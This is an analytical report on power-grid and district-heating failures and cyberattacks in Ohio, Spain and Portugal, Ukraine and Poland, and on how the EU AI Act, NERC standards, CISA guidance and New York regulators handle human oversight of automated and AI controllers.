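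The staff restored the equipment without realizing that an intruder had disabled it. Because maintenance was under way, they blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the event only for information. They spent more than two and a half hours restoring the equipment while the intruder was still in the network and could have disabled it again. The Ukrainian operators reduced this risk by isolating infected computers. If a plant's staff cannot explain why several controllers have stopped, they should disconnect the controllers from outside networks before reloading them, provided the plant can run safely that way.

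The factory reset made recovery quick but erased the controllers' logs, and investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened. When people may soon be without heat, restoring service has to come first, but staff could save the logs from one affected controller while they restart the others.

The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a minister as saying that the attacks disclosed in January came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's analysis is better evidence about the electricity grid and points to a smaller risk there. The minister's figure is close to the number of customers served by the large heat plant, where a successful attack could have been serious in freezing weather.

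### When people helped and when they could not

The cases differ most in how much time people had and what they knew during it:

| Case | Time for human action | What people achieved | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | An hour from the first line trip | Neighbours gave warnings, but nobody disconnected customers | Operators did not know their alarms had failed |
| Spain and Portugal | Half an hour for the oscillations, 84 seconds for the voltage | Operators damped the oscillations | Manual switching was too slow |
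| Ukraine | Hours, after the outage began | Staff restored power by hand | No remote control |
| Polish wind and solar farms | No immediate deadline | Generation continued without them | No staff on site |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Hours, after the shutdown | Staff restored the plant | A wrong idea of the cause |

Ohio's operators needed to know that their alarms had failed. They already had enough authority, so giving them more would have changed nothing. In 2022, Colorado households knew how hot their homes were but could not act on it. In Spain, better information at 12:32 would probably have come too late for manual action. The same information at 12:22, after the second oscillation, would have left operators about ten minutes to connect reactors or ask power plants to absorb more reactive power.

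People were most useful after something had failed, when the automatic controls had no suitable response and there was time to improvise. This was also true after the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Crews and operators restored the grid by starting some plants without outside power and drawing electricity from France and Morocco. Several local restarts failed, and operators had to re-energise those areas from neighbouring ones. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 a.m.

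Restoring power depended on backup systems that companies rarely need on a normal day. During the blackout, telephones failed at some distribution companies and power plants but kept working at the transmission companies. Some plants that should have been able to start without power from the grid had difficulty doing so. The panel recommends voice links that work for at least 24 hours without public networks, and realistic start-up tests and joint restoration exercises at least every three years.

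A building needs the same preparation on a smaller scale. If its cooling controllers stop, a facilities manager can recover as the Polish plant did only if backup programs are stored where the intruder cannot reach them and someone nearby knows how to load them. A company that manages fifty buildings from one office may have excellent remote control but no one within an hour's travel of the chiller.

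### What such reports leave out

Because investigators knew the outcome, they could pick out the few calls that mattered from the hundreds of messages and readings on an afternoon in Ohio. The operators received those calls one at a time, while their screens contradicted them. It is fair to criticise the lack of a check on the alarm program, since a company can install one before an emergency, but it is harder to say that an operator should have recognised the danger from a particular call.

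WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) also quotes the panel's caveats about missing facts. Owners of some generators had no fault recordings, so the panel could not establish why those units disconnected. Clocks at different sites did not agree closely enough to determine the exact order of events that happened within seconds of each other. The explanation of how the cascade began depends partly on these details, but the finding that reactors needed manual switching does not.

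The investigators' independence varies too. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists representatives of the Spanish and Portuguese grid companies as members of the investigating panel, although experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel. Affected companies have information that outsiders lack, but they also have reasons to favour some explanations.

None of these events has a comparison group. Nobody can repeat 28 April with automatic reactors, or test repair crews against software by assigning each to half of Ukraine's substations. Models provide some of the missing evidence, as in the calculations about disconnecting Cleveland's customers. But that model assumes a decision before 15:41 and does not show how anyone would have reached it.

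Failures are far better documented than successes. Suppose operators face 100 dangerous disturbances, contain 95 and lose control of five. If inquiries cover only the five, every report will describe people who acted too late, and a reader could conclude that operators never help. The same bias can make automation that prevents most problems look ineffective.

The Iberian case shows how easily an operator's success can go unreported. Operators damped two oscillations, and if the voltage had stayed steady after 12:22, there would have been no incident that met the European reporting criteria. Similarly, the attack on the smaller Polish plant came to light only because CERT Polska knew of the other attacks that day.

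The panel now recommends checks after every unexpected generator trip, even when the grid is otherwise normal, and CERT Polska wants companies to report unexplained failures. To provide evidence about human control, records of these events would need to include what the operator saw, what the automated controller proposed or did, when the operator intervened, and how much margin was left afterwards.

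## Rules that require a person in control

In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to disconnect customers but did not know they needed to. Besides formal authority, newer rules on AI cover what supervisors must understand and what the machine must let them do. Most still leave companies to decide whether an automated controller needs approval before it acts, how long a person has to veto an action, and what takes over when the controller stops.

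### When AI on a grid or heating network is high-risk

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these systems by use, and its infrastructure entry includes AI intended as a *safety component* in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A billing chatbot therefore falls outside this entry, even if a power company runs it.

A recital in the act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Software that relieves the overloaded line in the earlier examples seems to fit this description. GridOptions is harder to place, because a poor plan for tomorrow endangers nothing until an operator adopts it. Read literally, the recital might exclude software that balances supply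 and demand, because a grid cannot function without it. But recitals only help to interpret the articles, so a company would be unwise to rely on that reading.

The recital also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. These duties would therefore not apply to most intrusion detection systems, although a false alert from one could mislead an operator as badly as a wrong recommendation.

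Developers rarely build general-purpose language models for grids, but the high-risk duties could still apply to them. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes draft guidance that would require providers to meet these duties unless they consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts. A grid company that wants to connect such a model to its controls should therefore first check whether the provider's terms allow it.

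None of these duties applies yet. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the European Union published amendments on 24 July that took effect three days later, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which include the article on human oversight, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

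The 2024 text also exempted most systems already in use at the deadline, unless their design later changed significantly. If the same exemption applies to the new deadline, a controller installed in November 2027 could run for years without meeting the oversight requirements.

### What Article 14 gives the supervisor

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to this task must be able to:

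- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two items come closest to prescribing a design, since they require the system to have some form of override and some way to stop. The article does not require approval before each action, or a veto window. It does require approval for one other use, remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have required approval for electricity or heating too, but did not.

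"Safe state" is the hardest phrase in Article 14 for an engineer to satisfy. A program that recommends plans can simply stop, but switching off one that is holding a region's voltage steady may cause the emergency that the stop button was supposed to prevent. Article 14 doesn't name a fallback, but to comply in such cases the provider would need to include a handover to a simpler controller, much as Google's data-centre software hands over to the conventional rules.

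The item on over-reliance is weaker. A provider could try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual, but an instruction alone did not change how the students at the formaldehyde plant handled alarms. Providers of infrastructure systems also assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to check that the oversight works before the system is sold.

### North American standards regulate the people on duty

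NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. NERC wrote its operating standards for control rooms run by people, and they give more detail about who must be present than about what software may do. PER-003 requires companies to staff their real-time operating positions with certified system operators, and NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual.

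TOP-001 requires a transmission company to maintain reliability in its area, through its own actions or by issuing "Operating Instructions" to others. Generating companies and distributors must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. The glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. On a plain reading, software may open a transmission company's own breakers, but only a person can issue a command that other companies must obey under TOP-001.

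The same standard gives operators authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring and analysis tools. That authority addresses part of what went wrong in Ohio, where computer staff worked on the servers without telling the control room, but it would not have revealed that the alarm program had stalled.

Other standards cover training, load shedding and reporting:

| Standard | Requirement | What it leaves open |
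|---|---|---|
| PER-005 | Companies verify that operators can perform each real-time task, and do so within six months when a task is new or changed | Whether taking over from a failed controller is on the list of tasks |
| EOP-011 | Emergency plans include manual load shedding that operators can carry out in time and that overlaps as little as possible with automatic shedding | How many seconds or minutes "in time" means |
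| EOP-004 | Companies report major events, such as shedding 100 megawatts or losing all monitoring for 30 minutes, within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day, whichever is later | Whether software proposed the action, and whether anyone overrode it |
| CIP-008 | Companies report a cyber incident that compromised or disrupted critical systems within one hour of identifying it as reportable | How soon the control room hears of it |

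PER-005 matters most for keeping operators in practice. It requires companies that control the most critical parts of the grid to provide emergency training on simulators. If a company installs a controller that relieves overloads, its operators' job changes from finding remedies to supervising the software, and the company must verify within six months that they can do the new job. That is a long time to run a controller before anyone has tested its supervisors. The company also writes the list of tasks it checks. If the list includes "monitor the controller" but omits "relieve an overload without it", operators can pass every check while losing the skill they would need in an emergency.

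In May 2026 NERC published a voluntary guideline on large loads, such as data centres, whose consumption can drop or swing within seconds. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports NERC's view that such changes leave operators little or no room to respond in real time. As well as the companies NERC already regulates, the guideline addresses the loads' developers, owners and equipment makers, who can prevent the swings beforehand. It does not concern AI controllers, but the same approach could suit them too.

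### Guidance from nine agencies

The most specific advice on AI in control systems has no legal force. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, together representing seven countries, published it as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but companies may also apply it to older kinds of automation.

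The agencies' advice on human control depends on what the AI does. When AI only makes recommendations, companies can put them through their existing procedures for approving changes. When AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them, so the agencies advise companies to limit direct control without a person in the loop. If AI is changing a controller's logic, they advise adding points where a person has to step in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or doesn't match a second sensor's.

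The agencies are firmer about fallback than the AI Act is. They say every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should also set their own thresholds for switching, for instance when the AI's performance drops too low, and their emergency procedures should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. For the overloaded line, a company might switch to its old procedure whenever the software's predicted flow differs from the measured flow by more than 5 percent.

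The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment. Under that advice, the Greek prototype described earlier could run studies for an operator but should not decide whether to disconnect a district.

The agencies also warn that staff may lose skills, and suggest training them to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses. They tell companies to compare false alarms with the rate of real events, which is the calculation that made a 1 percent false-alarm rate look poor. Their worked example is an easy case, software that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and has read-only access to the plant's data. The agencies offer principles but few details for companies that want AI to act within seconds.

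### New York asks what utilities are using

Regulators need to know which AI systems utilities use before they can judge whether people control them. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their policies and procedures. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will assess these against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". The commission's concerns include fabricated output, cyberattacks and software that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

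New York utilities will have to report their AI use twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Regulators and companies have so far mentioned uses such as outage prediction, equipment inspection, customer service and drone image analysis, most of which are far from real-time control.

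The order does not require any particular arrangement for approval, veto or fallback. Its value depends on how much detail the commission obtains. An entry such as "AI for outage management" could describe a map of likely faults or a program that opens switches. A more useful inventory would list what each system can do without approval, how long a person has to object, and what happens if nobody responds. Other states may follow New York. *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (Roman, 2026) reports that in October Connecticut's attorney general petitioned the state's utility regulator for a review.

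### Rules for buildings

The nine agencies' definition of operational technology includes building management and fire control systems, so a facilities manager can use the same advice on fallback. The AI Act applies to buildings less directly. Its entry on heating covers supply, which suggests a district heating network more than the thermostat program in one office. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and gas appliances. Under the draft guidance that Paul, Weiss describe, both the component's stated purpose and the ways it could realistically fail would count. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 as the new high-risk deadlines, and the later one applies to these products.

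The European Union's 2024 directive on the energy performance of buildings requires automation in large non-residential buildings, where it is technically and economically feasible. The requirement already covers heating or cooling systems above 290 kilowatts and will extend to those above 70 kilowatts at the end of 2029. The automation must monitor energy use, allow adjustments and inform the responsible person about possible savings. These provisions concern efficiency and do not specify who makes decisions in an emergency.

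Fire codes are far more exact. An inspector needs only a minute to test one of the firefighters' fan switches described earlier. "Effective oversight" is harder to inspect, which may be why older rules about physical switches give people more definite power than newer rules about AI.

### An action due within 30 seconds

Suppose voltage is rising and generators will begin to disconnect in 30 seconds. Software needs 5 seconds to choose a reactor, and the reactor takes another 5 to connect. That leaves an operator at most 20 seconds to veto the choice. An operator who is watching that region might object in time, but one who is on the phone about another problem probably would not.

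| Rule | May the software act without approval? | What the person must still have |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, if the system is high-risk and meets the act's other duties | A way to override or reverse the action, and to stop the software safely |
| NERC's operating standards | Yes, on the company's own equipment | Certification, training and a place in the control room |
| The nine agencies' guidance | Preferably not, if the software is AI | A fallback to conventional or manual control |
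| New York's order | Yes | Nothing specific, but the utility must report the system |

The wording of Article 14 does not support reading it as a requirement for prior human approval, which would make fast automatic protection impossible. For some actions, it can be enough that a person can reverse them later, such as by disconnecting a reactor a minute after the system connects it. Reversing the command helps little when the action has lasting effects, such as tripping a plant that takes hours to restart, so the provider would need stronger safeguards before the action.

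NERC's standards have a similar effect in a different way. An operator who gives a power plant a spoken instruction must hear it repeated and then confirm it, which would take too long. Companies therefore have to rely on automatic equipment set up beforehand, as they already do for load shedding.

The agencies' advice points towards conventional automation for this job. A relay that connects a reactor at a fixed voltage is fast and easy to test. It would probably also fall outside the AI Act, which does not treat software that only follows rules set by people as AI. A company might therefore avoid most of these duties by using a simple relay, which is sensible if the relay works as well as AI would. But a badly chosen voltage threshold can do as much damage as a badly trained model, and rules that apply only to AI would not cover it.

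### Blame without control

One objection to all of these rules is that they may create a supervisor in name only. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In the 30-second example, the log would record that the operator received a warning and did not veto the action, which investigators could mistake for consent. The company could cite its human oversight in its defense, and the software's provider could say the company was responsible.

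The objection is strongest for a single fast action. It is weaker when a controller acts repeatedly, because a person who cannot stop the first bad action may still prevent later ones. That person's responsibility should begin once they have had enough time and information to notice the pattern.

Regulators mainly respond by putting duties on companies. The AI Act requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Breaches can cost companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NERC likewise imposes its penalties on companies. A retired NERC standard required companies to give operating personnel the responsibility and authority to act in real time, whereas TOP-001 now makes the company itself responsible for reliability. Putting these duties on companies protects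 operators from the regulator, but not necessarily from their employer or a court.

Better records can also help determine who was responsible for an incident. CISA and its partners advise companies to define everyone's responsibilities in advance, partly to avoid confusion over liability afterward. They also recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from an operator's. They say that "humans are responsible for functional safety" but do not specify which humans. To identify them, a log would also need to show how much time the operator had, what was on the screen, and which manager approved the length of the veto window.

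None of these rules fully requires proof that the supervisor can do the job. PER-005 comes closest, because it makes companies check people as well as documents. When New York's commission assesses utilities' procedures, it could go further by asking each utility to switch off a controller in a simulator without notice and report how many crews took over in time. If most crews failed, the utility would have to give operators more warning, add an automatic fallback, or stop counting the operator as a safeguard.
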